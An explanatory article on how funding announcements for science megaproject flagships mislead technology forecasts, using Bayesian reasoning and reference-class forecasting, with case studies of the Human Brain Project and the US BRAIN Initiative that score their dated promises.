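# How Science Megaproject Announcements Have Misled Technology Forecasts

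## What a funding announcement can tell a forecaster

Governments and companies often announce a large research or construction effort as a single project with a budget, a target date and a promised result. A government might commit a billion euros over ten years to a new kind of power station, or a company might commit many times that to data centers. A forecaster then has to decide whether the announcement makes the promised result more likely, and by how much.

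*What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) describes megaprojects as ventures that typically cost a billion dollars or more, take many years and involve many public and private parties. Flyvbjerg counts particle accelerators and computer systems among them, along with railways and dams. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Locatelli, 2018) notes that in some settings a $100 million project could qualify. Research programmes often cost less than railways, so here a megaproject, or flagship, means a research or construction programme of several hundred million dollars or more that its sponsors announce as one effort with a headline goal. The goal matters as much as the money, because a ministry can spend the same sum on a thousand unconnected grants without anyone promising a result by a certain date.

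### Five steps from money to benefit

Suppose a government announces $1 billion for a new kind of scanner that is meant to lead to a treatment for some disease within ten years. Five things have to happen for the treatment to arrive on time.

The *promised money* is the amount announced in the press release. The *spent money* is what the project receives and pays out, which depends on later budgets and on whether partners contribute. The *built capacity* is what the money buys, such as a working scanner, a laboratory or trained staff. The *technical milestone* is a result that an outsider can check, such as a sequenced genome or a fusion reaction that releases more energy than it takes in. The *promised benefit* is the use that justified the project to the public, such as a cure, cheap power or a thinking machine.

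The announcement is direct evidence of the first step only. It shows that the sponsors have said they will pay. Everything further down is inference, and the inference weakens quickly, as some purely illustrative figures show:

| Step | Chance of success, on time, given the step before | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promised money | already happened | 1.00 |
| Spent money | 0.8 | 0.80 |
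| Built capacity | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Technical milestone | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Promised benefit | 0.4 | 0.096 |

None of the individual chances looks hopeless, yet the benefit arrives on time with a probability of only about 0.10. (The multiplication doesn't assume that the steps are independent. Each figure is already conditional: 0.5 for the milestone means that half of the projects that get their capacity built go on to reach the milestone.)

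The table also shows that better news about funding would raise the final figure only slightly. If the government paid the full billion into a locked account on the first day, the 0.8 would become 1, and the final figure would rise from 0.096 to 0.12. Good reason to raise the last link from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the final figure to 0.19, but in this example a funding announcement can't strengthen the weak links.

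The figure of 0.10 is the chance that this project delivers the benefit by the promised date. The benefit may still come late, or from a rival method that no minister announced, and a forecaster who cares about the disease more than the scanner has to include those routes too. Long chains are also easy to abuse, because anyone who splits any project into ten steps and gives each a generous-sounding 0.8 will get a final probability of 0.11. That is a reason to fix the number of steps in advance and to take the probabilities from the record of past projects wherever one exists.

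### How far the news should move a forecast

A forecaster usually has some opinion about a technology before the announcement. The likelihood ratio measures how far the announcement should shift that opinion. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The online explainer *Bayes' rule* states that the odds before the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, equal the odds after it.

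Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a technology will work by 2035, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Sponsors then announce a flagship project with that date as its goal. If the probability of such an announcement is 0.6 when the technology is on course and 0.4 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which raises the forecast from 20% to about 27%.

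So the announcement is some evidence, but a move from 20% to 27% is small compared with the impression a billion-dollar launch makes. A forecaster who jumps from 20% to 80% after reading the press release is implicitly assuming that sponsors are sixteen times as likely to launch the flagship when the technology is on course as when it isn't.

The true ratio is probably usually much lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. An announcement does nothing to undermine the competing hypothesis that the sponsors would have announced the project even if the technology were not ready. Flyvbjerg lists four attractions that drive large projects: engineers enjoy building the first or biggest of something, politicians want visible monuments, firms and unions want the contracts and jobs, and designers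 want to make something beautiful. None of these depends on whether the technology is ready. Competition for funds also lowers the ratio. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how cities competing for national rail money have a strong incentive to present low costs and high benefits, because a city that was alone in giving honest figures would lose out.

A funding announcement would be strong evidence if sponsors seldom made one without good grounds. That is more plausible when they lose their own money or position if the project fails, when they release funds only after an independent check, or when they have a record of keeping quiet about work that isn't ready. The evidence is also strong when the announcement comes with a demonstration that others can examine, though most of it then comes from the demonstration, which would be just as informative without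 the funding.

The ratio also depends on which claim the forecaster is testing. The same launch might have a ratio of 10 for "construction will start within two years" and 1.1 for "patients will have a treatment within ten years". Much of the error comes from applying the first ratio to the second claim.

Forecasters can also go wrong by treating repeated announcements as independent evidence. Three independent announcements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a forecast from 20% to about 46%. But if the second and third governments launched their programmes because the first one had, their announcements are mostly evidence of rivalry between governments, and the combined ratio stays close to 1.5.

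### Where the starting estimate comes from

The 20% in that example was arbitrary. One respectable way to get such a number is reference-class forecasting, which uses the outcomes of similar past projects (the reference class) as the starting estimate for a new one. The idea goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people forecast badly largely because they neglect the outcomes of comparable cases. Planners tend to take what researchers later called the inside view, thinking through the details of their own project and imagining how it will go. Forecasters who take the outside view ignore most of those details and look at how projects of this kind usually turn out.

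Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's own story about the difference. Kahneman belonged to a team that was writing a curriculum for a new school subject in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed. The expert admitted that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was, if anything, slightly below average. The expert had known all this from the start but had still written down an inside-view estimate. The team carried on, finished eight years later, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

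Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Place the new project in that distribution, which usually means pulling the planners' estimate towards the average of the class and widening the range around it.

Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. Flyvbjerg and a consultancy calculated from 172 finished road projects that planners who will accept only a 20% risk of overspending should add 32% to their estimate, so a £100 million road needs a budget of £132 million. The method has since spread, and *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) follows the same three steps.

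The method works even if forecasters don't know why planners get things wrong. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism bias, where planners fool themselves, from strategic misrepresentation, where they misstate the figures to win approval. The record of past outcomes corrects for both. But where planners profit from an optimistic forecast, Flyvbjerg expects little demand for a better one unless promoters carry the risk of being wrong.

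Research flagships are harder to forecast this way than roads. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right reference class is difficult to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as both art and science. The same paper acknowledges that the outside view can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes. This is a serious gap when a programme aims at something nobody has done before, and it can make forecasts too optimistic or too pessimistic.

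A partial remedy is to use a different reference class for each of the five steps. There are many precedents for whether governments pay out what they announce and whether large scientific buildings get finished, but those for whether a wholly new kind of machine will cure a disease are few and disputable. The outside view's figures toward the bottom of the table above therefore deserve less confidence than those at the top.

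A forecaster can also count the announcement twice. If the reference class consists of projects that sponsors announced with a budget and a date, its success rate already reflects the evidence such announcements provide, so multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would be an error. The ratio applies to a starting estimate that ignores the announcement, such as one based on how long similar technologies have taken to mature, with or without a flagship project.

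### What promises are for

So far we have treated the announcement as a forecast that may be biased, but sociologists who study technological promises would say that this misdescribes it. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) followed promises at several levels, from a single research project at the Dutch company AKZO to the international race for high-definition television. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Once enough people accept that a technology is coming, they have to work on it, and the promise protects that work from cancellation. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) accordingly propose that scholars look *at* the future instead of *into* it, and study how people use claims about the future to raise resources and coordinate.

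*On the economics of techno-scientific promises* explains that backers have to believe a promise before its promoters have delivered anything, so promoters need an urgent problem and a credible solution. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, argues that the promise will almost necessarily overstate the case, because a modest one would not attract enough allies or investment. Brown's field was biotechnology, where competition for attention is intense, and the argument should apply less to a sponsor that has no rivals and has already secured its money.

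Promises also differ in whom they are meant to recruit. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, contrast fields where governments produce the vision to attract engineers with fields where engineers produce it to attract governments. A forecaster who relies on the second kind of vision is treating a funding application as a prediction.

Announcements can mislead forecasters without anyone lying. Brown and Michael borrow the idea of a "certainty trough" from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. Researchers close to the experiments are unsure of them because they see what goes wrong, and hostile outsiders are unsure for other reasons. The most confident people are those in between, who use the knowledge without producing it. Brown and Michael add that the same scientist can be cautious in the laboratory and certain in front of investors. Forecasters and funding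 officials are mostly in the middle group, so their agreement adds little to what the promoters have already told them.

However, a promise can help bring about its own fulfilment by attracting investment, talent and legitimacy. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays on artificial general intelligence, takes this point from *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). An announcement can therefore be evidence that a project will succeed even if its sponsors had no special knowledge when they made it. The strength of this evidence depends on the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage is holding progress back. If a field lacks only money and people, a flagship project may supply what it needs. If it lacks a basic idea, the money will increase other inputs without removing the constraint.

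An announcement can also be evidence against a technology's success. According to Brown, Van Lente found that advocates sometimes have to promote a technology more heavily because its problems are becoming visible, until the effort grows too great and expectations collapse. A bolder promise late in a programme's life could therefore have a likelihood ratio below 1, in which case a forecaster should lower the estimate.

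### The scoring rule

Judging a promise fairly requires a record that nobody can change afterwards. For each project, the record lists the promise as its sponsors first worded it, the date they attached to it, the money the project received, the outcome, and who relied on the promise in a forecast.

The first wording of an announcement matters because, as Brown and Michael observe, people commonly redefine earlier expectations to fit the outcome. Sponsors can do this openly through goal substitution, in which they replace the announced goal with an easier one and judge the project by that. The new goal may be sensible and worth the money, but it isn't what forecasters were told to expect.

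The announced date lets a forecaster measure slippage, the gap between that date and the actual or currently expected one. Late results and results that never arrive are both misses, but a forecaster needs to tell them apart. The amount of money received helps a forecaster interpret a failure. If a project failed after getting half its budget, that is weak evidence that the science was impossible, but good evidence about how reliable announcements are.

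The outcome has separate entries for the technical milestone and the promised benefit, because a project can reach one on schedule and miss the other by decades. The last entry records who relied on the promise, and it is often the hardest to fill in. A failed promise misled no one if no forecaster believed it, however much money it cost. The entry also covers the opposite error, in which a forecaster dismissed an announcement as hype and the result came on time or early.

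## The Human Brain Project: a simulated human brain by 2023

The Human Brain Project was a European research programme that ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and involved about 500 scientists. It was best known for its goal of building a working computer simulation of the whole human brain. Its founder, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), had been giving dates for that goal for years before the European Union funded the project.

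### From a sliver of rat brain to a billion euros

In 2005 Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, with a supercomputer from IBM. Its first target was a cortical column, a cylinder of tissue about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres tall, which Markram took to be the basic processing unit of the brain's outer layer. The team built a virtual version of this column from a newborn rat's brain, using a few tens of thousands of model neurons. In 2008 they gave it a simulated electrical jolt, and the neurons began signalling to one another in patterns nobody had programmed.

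This was a real result, and Markram drew a very large conclusion from it. In *Out of the Blue*, Lehrer (2008) quotes him saying "Now we just have to scale it up" and predicting that in ten years "this computer will be talking to us". A human brain has about 89 billion neurons, so scaling up meant simulating a few million times as many neurons as the column contained.

Markram made the best-known version of the promise in *A brain in a supercomputer* (2009), a July talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford about the plan to model the whole brain. Orbiter (2019), writing on the talk's tenth anniversary, quotes its central claim: "We can do it within 10 years". Markram also offered to send TED a hologram that would talk to the audience.

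Markram's target date then began to change. In a June 2011 keynote to supercomputing specialists in Hamburg, he gave 2023 as the date for a cell-by-cell simulation, according to insideHPC's *Digital Brain by 2023?* (2011). A French article on RT Flash reported that he hoped for one to three billion euros from the European Union and promised, if funded, an infrastructure able to simulate the human brain and test drugs on it from 2023. A year after the Hamburg keynote, Markram wrote in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* that a first simulated human brain might be running by about 2020.

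Throughout this period, Markram was competing for money from the European Commission. The Commission feared that Europe was falling behind the United States in computing, and in 2009 it had started a contest for "flagship" projects worth at least €1 billion each. The brain simulator reached the last six. Markram defended the plan before the Swiss Academy of Sciences in January 2012, but other neuroscientists were unimpressed, and Waldrop's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* quotes one of them calling it "crap". Neuroscientists had little say in the decision. Stefan Theil's 2015 Scientific American investigation, *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, describes a secret jury of 25 experts that included at least one neuroscientist and drew the rest from other fields.

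On 28 January 2013 the European Commission announced the two winners, the Human Brain Project and a programme to develop uses for graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. Each was to receive one billion euros over ten years, according to the Commission's *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013).

### What a cell-level simulation would have needed

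A simulation of this kind needs a mathematical model of every neuron, a computer fast enough to run all the models together, and a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect to each other.

The neuron models were fairly well developed. In 2005, modelling a single neuron took a powerful computer and a three-year PhD, but by 2007 Blue Brain had automated the work for any neuron with recorded electrical behaviour.

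In the 2012 article, Markram estimated that a petaflop machine, which does a million billion operations per second, could simulate a rat brain of 200 million neurons. The human brain has about 445 times as many neurons, so if the computing power needed grows in proportion, simulating it would take roughly half an exaflop (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). Markram expected the first exaflop machines around 2020, so by his estimate the project only had to wait for a powerful enough computer.

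The wiring was much harder. Neurons connect at junctions called synapses, and Markram's figures for the number of synapses varied from 100 trillion in the 2012 article to a thousand trillion in the Hamburg keynote. He agreed with the critics that nobody could measure them all, so he proposed to skip the measurement. He argued that the brain grows according to rules, and that a team that worked out the rules could generate the wiring.

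Blue Brain made some progress this way. In 2020 Markram told Mackenzie, in *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, that the team had used sparse tracing data to predict 88 billion synapses among the roughly 11 million neurons of the mouse neocortex. But the method derives rules from sparse data, and those rules can be wrong in ways the same data won't reveal.

By Markram's own estimate, the petaflop machines of 2012 were already powerful enough to simulate a rat brain. Yet in 2020 Blue Brain was still planning a first draft of a mouse brain, which is smaller, for some time between 2024 and 2028, so computing power can't have been what delayed it. Markram blamed a lack of data. He had expected neuroscientists to pool their measurements in shared databases with common standards, but this had happened only in part. The human brain would be harder still, because there is far less data about it.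 The main constraint was therefore knowledge of the brain's parts and connections, whereas in 2012 Markram had said it would probably be funding.

Many neuroscientists had a more basic objection, that even a perfect copy would explain little about memory or emotion, just as copying a computer atom by atom would reveal little about its software. Markram replied that building the copy would show which facts were missing and where to look for them. That is a reasonable argument for modeling brain circuits, but it doesn't show that a whole brain could be simulated by 2023.

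### The money and the revolt

According to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Human brain and graphene win FET*, the Commission was to provide half of the €1 billion announced in the press release, and the participants the other half. The first instalment was only €54 million over 30 months, about 5% of the announced figure.

The project received €607 million in total, €406 million of it from the EU, according to *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a retrospective in Scientific American that first appeared in *Nature* in August 2023. The European Commission's ten-year assessment, however, describes the whole €607 million as EU funding. By the first account, if the planned budget is split evenly, the EU paid about 81% of its half and the other funders about 40% of theirs. The shortfall was already visible in 2015, when few of the member states whose ministries and institutions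 were supposed to contribute had committed anything.

The project ran into trouble before it had received most of its money. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a large block of research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and thought, and 18 laboratories left the project. That July more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter attacking the project's management and science. The letter soon had more than 800 signatures.

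The project's board of directors responded in September by setting up a mediation committee of 27 scientists. The committee's 53-page report came out in March 2015, and all but two of the members agreed with the critics on nearly every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and that board members' own projects benefited from its decisions. Markram also sat on all the advisory boards while reporting to them. The mediators blamed the project for "unrealistic expectations" that had damaged its scientific credibility. They asked the project to set a few objectives it could achieve in the time available, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and open part of the budget to competition.

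In February 2015, shortly before the report appeared, the directors voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger board. Markram lost control of the project, and the new management told every group, including his, to reapply for funding every two years.

This upheaval and the missing €393 million both did damage, but the goal appears to have been out of reach even for a better-run project with full funding. Blue Brain, which continued at EPFL under Markram with the original ambition intact, also missed the date by a wide margin.

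### What the project produced

The Human Brain Project did produce a lot of neuroscience, including more than 3,000 papers and the Human Brain Atlas, a three-dimensional map of around 200 brain areas based on post-mortem tissue. The atlas accounts for differences between individuals, and researchers have used it to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. Another group mapped the hippocampus's CA1 region, which is important for memory and has about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. That map was the closest the project came, at human scale, to its original aim of simulating the brain, and it covers roughly one in 18,000 of the brain's neurons.

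The project's main product was EBRAINS, an online platform where scientists can find brain data, run models and book supercomputer time. When the project ended, EBRAINS held more than 1,000 datasets and had about 8,500 returning users from some 1,500 institutions. In March 2023, the Commission turned down a €38 million application to keep the platform running. It reopened the call in June and granted the €38 million in January 2024 for work until 2026.

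The result closest to patients is EPINOV, a French trial of brain models in epilepsy surgery. When drugs don't control a person's epilepsy, surgeons can help by removing the tissue where seizures start, if they can find it. The EPINOV team uses scans to model each patient's brain as a network of regions. It gives each region an equation for seizure activity and adjusts the equations until they match recordings from electrodes inside the patient's head. The team then uses the adjusted model to estimate where the seizures begin.

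According to the Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes' *Closing Ceremony of RHU-EPINOV project* (2023), 12 French surgery centres enrolled the trial's 356 patients, and the researchers produced 166 personalised brain reports for comparison with a control group. The institute says the €5.3 million budget came from the French National Research Agency, so the Human Brain Project can claim only part of the achievement. However, the model's developer, Viktor Jirsa, has said that the work would not have been possible outside EBRAINS.

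Nobody knows yet whether the software helps. At a summit in 2025 the researchers presented first insights and two case studies. In one case, according to the model, a smaller operation might have stopped the seizures. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* puts the end of the evaluation phase in late 2026, with data analysis to follow. The company commercialising the software will need further clinical tests before hospitals can adopt it.

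The EPINOV model describes the activity of whole brain regions instead of individual cells, so it needs far less computing power and data. The project's best prospect for patients therefore came from a kind of model that avoids the problem Markram had set out to solve.

### How the goal changed

*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024), an evaluation done for the Commission, was very favourable. It credits the project with creating a new paradigm of digital neuroscience and with achieving one of its primary goals, EBRAINS. It also reports that the project exceeded its targets on 9 of 15 performance indicators, particularly those that counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it.

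Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist in the project, called its output fragmented and told *Nature*, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who signed the 2014 letter and left the project, said it should have produced a conceptual breakthrough in ten years but hadn't.

Both sides had ties to the project. Wolf had quarrelled with it. The panel reported to the Commission, which had funded the programme, and the head of the department responsible wrote the foreword. The panel members describe themselves as experts who had observed and evaluated the project over its ten years, and they took usage figures for EBRAINS from *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the project's own closing report. Being close to the funder is different from having taken the project's money, but it is a reason to give more weight to the panel's concessions than to its praise.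 Pipa and colleagues concede, for instance, that the early work on cognition produced no major breakthroughs, that the effort to link the microscopic level to behaviour "is still in its early phase", and that cell-scale simulation of large models needs computing resources most researchers can't get.

The two sides disagree less about what the project did than about which goal to judge it by. The panel took the specific objective to be a shared computing infrastructure that would help neuroscientists collect and model data. In its closing text, the Human Brain Project likewise quotes a 2012 summary about laying a "technical foundation" for brain research, then declares that it "has delivered". A later description of the project on the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's website concedes that "even the best-funded single research initiative will not scale to the necessary level" for a full decoding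 of the brain.

This is a clear case of goal substitution, though the softer goal was there from the start. The Human Brain Project's October 2010 proposal gave its main goal as "to pave the way to simulating the complete human brain", which a project can do without simulating a complete brain. The formal grant proposal put infrastructure first and said the project would "ultimately" emulate the brain's abilities. Meanwhile, the project promised audiences a simulated brain by a set date. When it missed that date, it held itself to the more cautious goal in its proposals.

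In the 2020 interview, Markram defended the gap by calling the public claims "vision statements" and blaming media hype. Calling them vision statements is fair, since the grants listed narrower scientific milestones, but blaming the media is hard to accept because Markram himself gave the ten-year figure on stage and wrote the 2012 magazine article.

The new goal may well have been better. Even Peter Dayan, who sat on the mediation committee, and Zachary Mainen, who helped organise the protest letter, fully supported the plan to build data tools and models. But forecasters who expected a simulated brain by 2023 were still wrong.

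Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who wasn't part of the project, has said it may not have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". The account of Christoph Ebell, who became executive director after the upheaval, supports this. He told Theil that politicians had wanted to help European industry catch up and that Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". He also described meetings in which someone would ask for a more exciting write-up and everyone, including the scientists, would then repeat the bigger promise. The graphene programme is a partial counterexample, because it won the same prize on the same day with an engineering mission that didn't promise a thinking machine.

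O'Leary is probably right about the brain proposal. If so, the contest rewarded ambition, and the award gave almost no information about whether the goal was feasible. A forecaster in January 2013 should have given the award a likelihood ratio close to 1 for "a simulated human brain by 2023". The reaction in Bern a year earlier was much better evidence, and it counted against the forecast.

### Scoring the forecasts

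Most of the dated forecasts came from Markram, and five of them are specific enough to score.

| Made in | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | The Blue Brain computer talks to people | 2018 | Missed |
| 2009 | A simulated human brain | 2019 | Missed |
| 2011 | A human brain simulated at the level of cells | 2023 | Missed |
| 2012 | First simulations of the human brain | About 2020 | Missed at the level of cells; simpler models of whole brain regions exist |
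| 2020 | First draft of a whole mouse brain | 2024–2028 | Still within the window |

Markram's first four targets were each 8 to 12 years away when he set them. By 2020, the simulation of a human brain had no target date. Markram told Mackenzie that it would need a new phase of the project and a computer 1,000 times more powerful than Blue Brain's, and that it was not yet on the roadmap.

Of the forecasters who relied on the promise, the European Commission spent the most money. The Kurzweil Library's *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* (2013), on the website of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, also brought the plan to simulate a human brain in a supercomputer to readers interested in machine intelligence. Markram's missed targets count against any timeline for whole-brain emulation, the idea of running a particular brain as software, that took 2023 as its starting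 point. They don't affect Kurzweil's own best-known forecast, that a computer will pass for a human in conversation by 2029, because it is older than the project and doesn't depend on it.

Part of Markram's 2008 forecast came true a few years after 2018, when chatbots such as ChatGPT began talking to people fluently. Their makers had trained them on text rather than simulating a brain. Pipa and colleagues observe that this boom in industrial AI happened in parallel with the project and ran mostly on graphics chips, and that the project's own brain-inspired chips shifted towards AI applications in response. A forecaster who dismissed all of Markram's claims would have been right to doubt the brain simulation but would also have wrongly ruled out computers that talk fluently.

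The simulation work that continued into 2025 and 2026 mostly resembles EPINOV, fitting models of brain regions to individual patients. Jirsa, now chief science officer of EBRAINS, said in MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Digital Brain Twin to Enhance Surgery for Drug-Resistant Epileptic Patients* that an exact model of a human brain isn't possible today but may be one day. Jirsa added that understanding how the brain works on a large scale doesn't require copying every detail.

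## The BRAIN Initiative: tools on time, understanding and cures not

The BRAIN Initiative is a United States research programme that pays for new ways to record, map and control brain cells. President Obama launched it on 2 April 2013, about two months after the European Commission picked the Human Brain Project, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, issued its first grants in 2014. Its full name, Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies, emphasises tools over findings. Its planners set numerical targets for specific dates, most of which have now passed, though they promised nothing as vivid as a simulated human brain.

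### A million neurons by 2028

In March 2013, a few weeks before the launch, eleven scientists set out a proposal in the journal *Science* for what they called the Brain Activity Map. Neuroscientists could study single neurons in detail and could watch a whole human brain in a scanner, but they had few ways to see the circuits in between, where thousands or millions of neurons act together. The eleven wanted tools that would record every neuron in such a circuit and control each one separately, and they wanted to use those tools to work out what circuits do. (They also argued that the investment would pay for itself, pointing to the economic returns credited to the Human Genome Project.)

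Within five years of publication, by 2018, they wrote, researchers should be able to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons. By 2023 the number should be at least ten times as high, and by 2028 researchers should be able to observe a million neurons "with markedly reduced invasiveness". These targets were bold, since the electrodes and fast microscopes of the time typically recorded between tens and hundreds of neurons at once, according to *BRAIN 2025* (2014), the plan that an NIH working group drew up after the initiative's launch.

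The 2018 forecast is the hardest to judge. By mid-2014 researchers had already recorded up to 100,000 neurons, at low speed, in the transparent larval zebrafish, so on a loose reading the forecast came true almost as soon as it was made. Mammal brains are much harder to record because they scatter light. In *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution*, Demas, Manley and colleagues (2021) recorded about a million neurons in a mouse, which they put at over a hundred times what the rival methods they compared could record. That implies those rivals could record around 10,000 neurons or fewer in 2021, so the 2018 target was probably missed or only just met in mice.

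In the same work, the team recorded 207,030 neurons about five times a second in one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer, meeting the 2023 target two years early. Across both hemispheres, they recorded 1,065,289 neurons about twice a second, seven years ahead of the target date for a million.

### How light beads microscopy works

Demas and colleagues' method, light beads microscopy, builds on two-photon microscopy, the standard way to watch neurons below the surface of a living brain. The mice carry a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron fires and calcium enters it. A two-photon microscope focuses a laser pulse on one spot, collects the glow and moves to the next spot. It normally has to scan a volume of tissue one flat plane at a time.

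The glow from each spot fades in 6 or 7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), but the team's laser fires only once every 200 nanoseconds or so, which leaves most of the time between pulses unused. The new method fills that time with delayed copies of each pulse. A loop of mirrors traps the pulse and lets about 8% of the remaining light escape toward the brain on every lap. Each lap delays the light and moves its focus to a slightly shallower depth. A second loop doubles the number of copies from 15 to 30, spaced 6.7 nanoseconds apart, so together they take 201 nanoseconds, almost exactly the gap between pulses. Because each copy arrives at its own moment, the timing of a flash shows which depth it came from, and one sweep across the surface records 30 planes.

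The mirror has to let out 8% of the light per lap because brain tissue scatters the beam. Scattering weakens the useful part of the beam by a factor of e roughly every 200 micrometres of depth, and the planes sit about 16 micrometres apart. For every plane to come out equally bright, each copy must be e^(−16/200), or about 0.92, times as strong as the one before it, which means losing about 0.08 of the light on each lap. The team sampled the tissue only every 5 micrometres, which they found to be about the widest spacing at which software could still pick out individual cell bodies.

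The result reaches the number in the 2028 forecast but probably doesn't meet its condition of "markedly reduced invasiveness", which the eleven never defined. To get a clear view, surgeons replaced an 8 mm-wide disc of each mouse's skull with glass, and a metal bar held the animal's head still above a treadmill. The deadline is still more than a year away.

The method also falls short of the proposal's wider aim, which was to record neural activity with millisecond precision. A neuron's electrical spike lasts about a millisecond. At 2.2 volumes a second, the microscope returns to each neuron every 455 milliseconds. Scanning faster would help only up to a point, because the calcium signal is an indirect trace of the spikes that takes about 200 milliseconds to rise and 550 to decay. The million-neuron recording can show that two neurons were active in the same half-second, but it can't show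 which fired first. It also stops about 0.6 mm below the surface, so it misses everything deeper in the brain, and it controls nothing. (The eleven wrote "and/or" between monitoring and controlling, so recording alone satisfies the wording of their first forecast.)

The team thanked the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, the Kavli Foundation and Bristol-Myers Squibb for funding. The institute is one of the ten NIH institutes that run the BRAIN Initiative, and one of the eleven proposers worked for the Kavli Foundation. The team didn't specify in the acknowledgements whether the institute's grants were BRAIN awards, so the Initiative's share of the credit is uncertain.

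In Rockefeller University's *New microscopy technique reveals activity of one million neurons*, Alipasha Vaziri, the senior scientist on the project, said there was no good reason why the group hadn't done it five years earlier, because "the microscope and laser technology existed. No one thought of it." If that is right, the lack of an idea held the work back, and the group could have recorded one million neurons by 2016.

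The money may still have mattered. The idea extended known methods (other groups had already sent pulses around mirror loops, though with fewer copies), and such an idea is more likely to turn up when more people are paid to look for it. But nobody could have predicted the date from trends in lasers or microscopes. The eleven got the number right, but their dates should have had an error bar of many years in both directions.

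### The plan of 2014

The working group behind the 2014 plan had 15 members, three of whom had signed the Brain Activity Map proposal. It set seven goals:

1. Identify all the cell types in the brain.
2. Map the connections between cells, from single synapses to the whole brain.
3. Record large numbers of neurons in action.
4. Switch neurons on and off to test what they cause.
5. Develop theory and methods of data analysis.
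6. Study the human brain directly and treat its disorders.
7. Combine all of this to explain how brain activity becomes thought, emotion, perception and action.

The ten-year plan ran from fiscal year (FY) 2016 to FY2025, which ended in September 2025. The first five years were mainly for building tools and the second five mainly for discoveries. Most of the plan's later chapters end with dated milestones, and five of those milestones are a fair sample.

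| Milestone | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-draft census of cell types for all major regions of the mouse brain | FY2025 | Met early |
| Cell census for selected regions in humans and other primates | FY2025 | Met early, in draft |
| Instruments that record 1–10 million neurons in a behaving mammal | FY2021–25 | Met in 2021, at the bottom of the range |
| Fine-scale wiring maps of key brain areas in several animals, after recording their behaviour and brain activity | FY2025 | Unclear |
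| High-resolution recording and stimulation for a broad range of clinical uses | FY2021–27 | Partly met; still experimental |

The cell census is the clearest success. In a 2024 message to researchers, the Initiative's director, John Ngai, listed a complete cell map of the mouse brain covering more than 32 million cells, along with draft atlases of human and other primate brains from a collaboration of over 250 scientists. This is the Initiative's own account, but the atlases are public and other laboratories can check them. The planners had asked only for a first draft, admitting that neuroscientists didn't agree on what a cell type is.

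The wiring maps had a harder start. The planners cited a rough estimate that tracing every connection in one cubic millimetre of cortex would take 10,000 person-years and cost more than $100 million. They asked for software that would cut the tracing time by a factor of 100 to 1,000 within five years. Ngai's selective 2024 list of highlights includes no wiring map, which is weak evidence that the goal was missed.

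Among human devices, Ngai cited implants that restore lost speech and brain stimulators that adapt to the individual patient, for conditions from Parkinson's disease to depression. The plan had gone further and called for a "brain button" by FY2025, a self-contained implant with no wires through the skull that could record and stimulate large numbers of neurons. Ngai listed no such device. The stimulators are also some way from routine medical use. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026), a favorable account by a long-standing foundation partner of the Initiative, describes one for severe post-traumatic stress disorder that detects a patient's fear-related brain activity and responds to it, but the evidence is still a small pilot study.

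### The money came, unevenly

The working group asked for funding to rise to $400 million a year by FY2020, then for $500 million a year from FY2021 to FY2025. It said it had done no detailed cost analysis. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* shows that Congress came close to the later figure on average.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Received ($ million) | Of which from the 21st Century Cures Act |
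| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 500 | 620 | 152 |
| 2023 | 500 | 680 | 450 |
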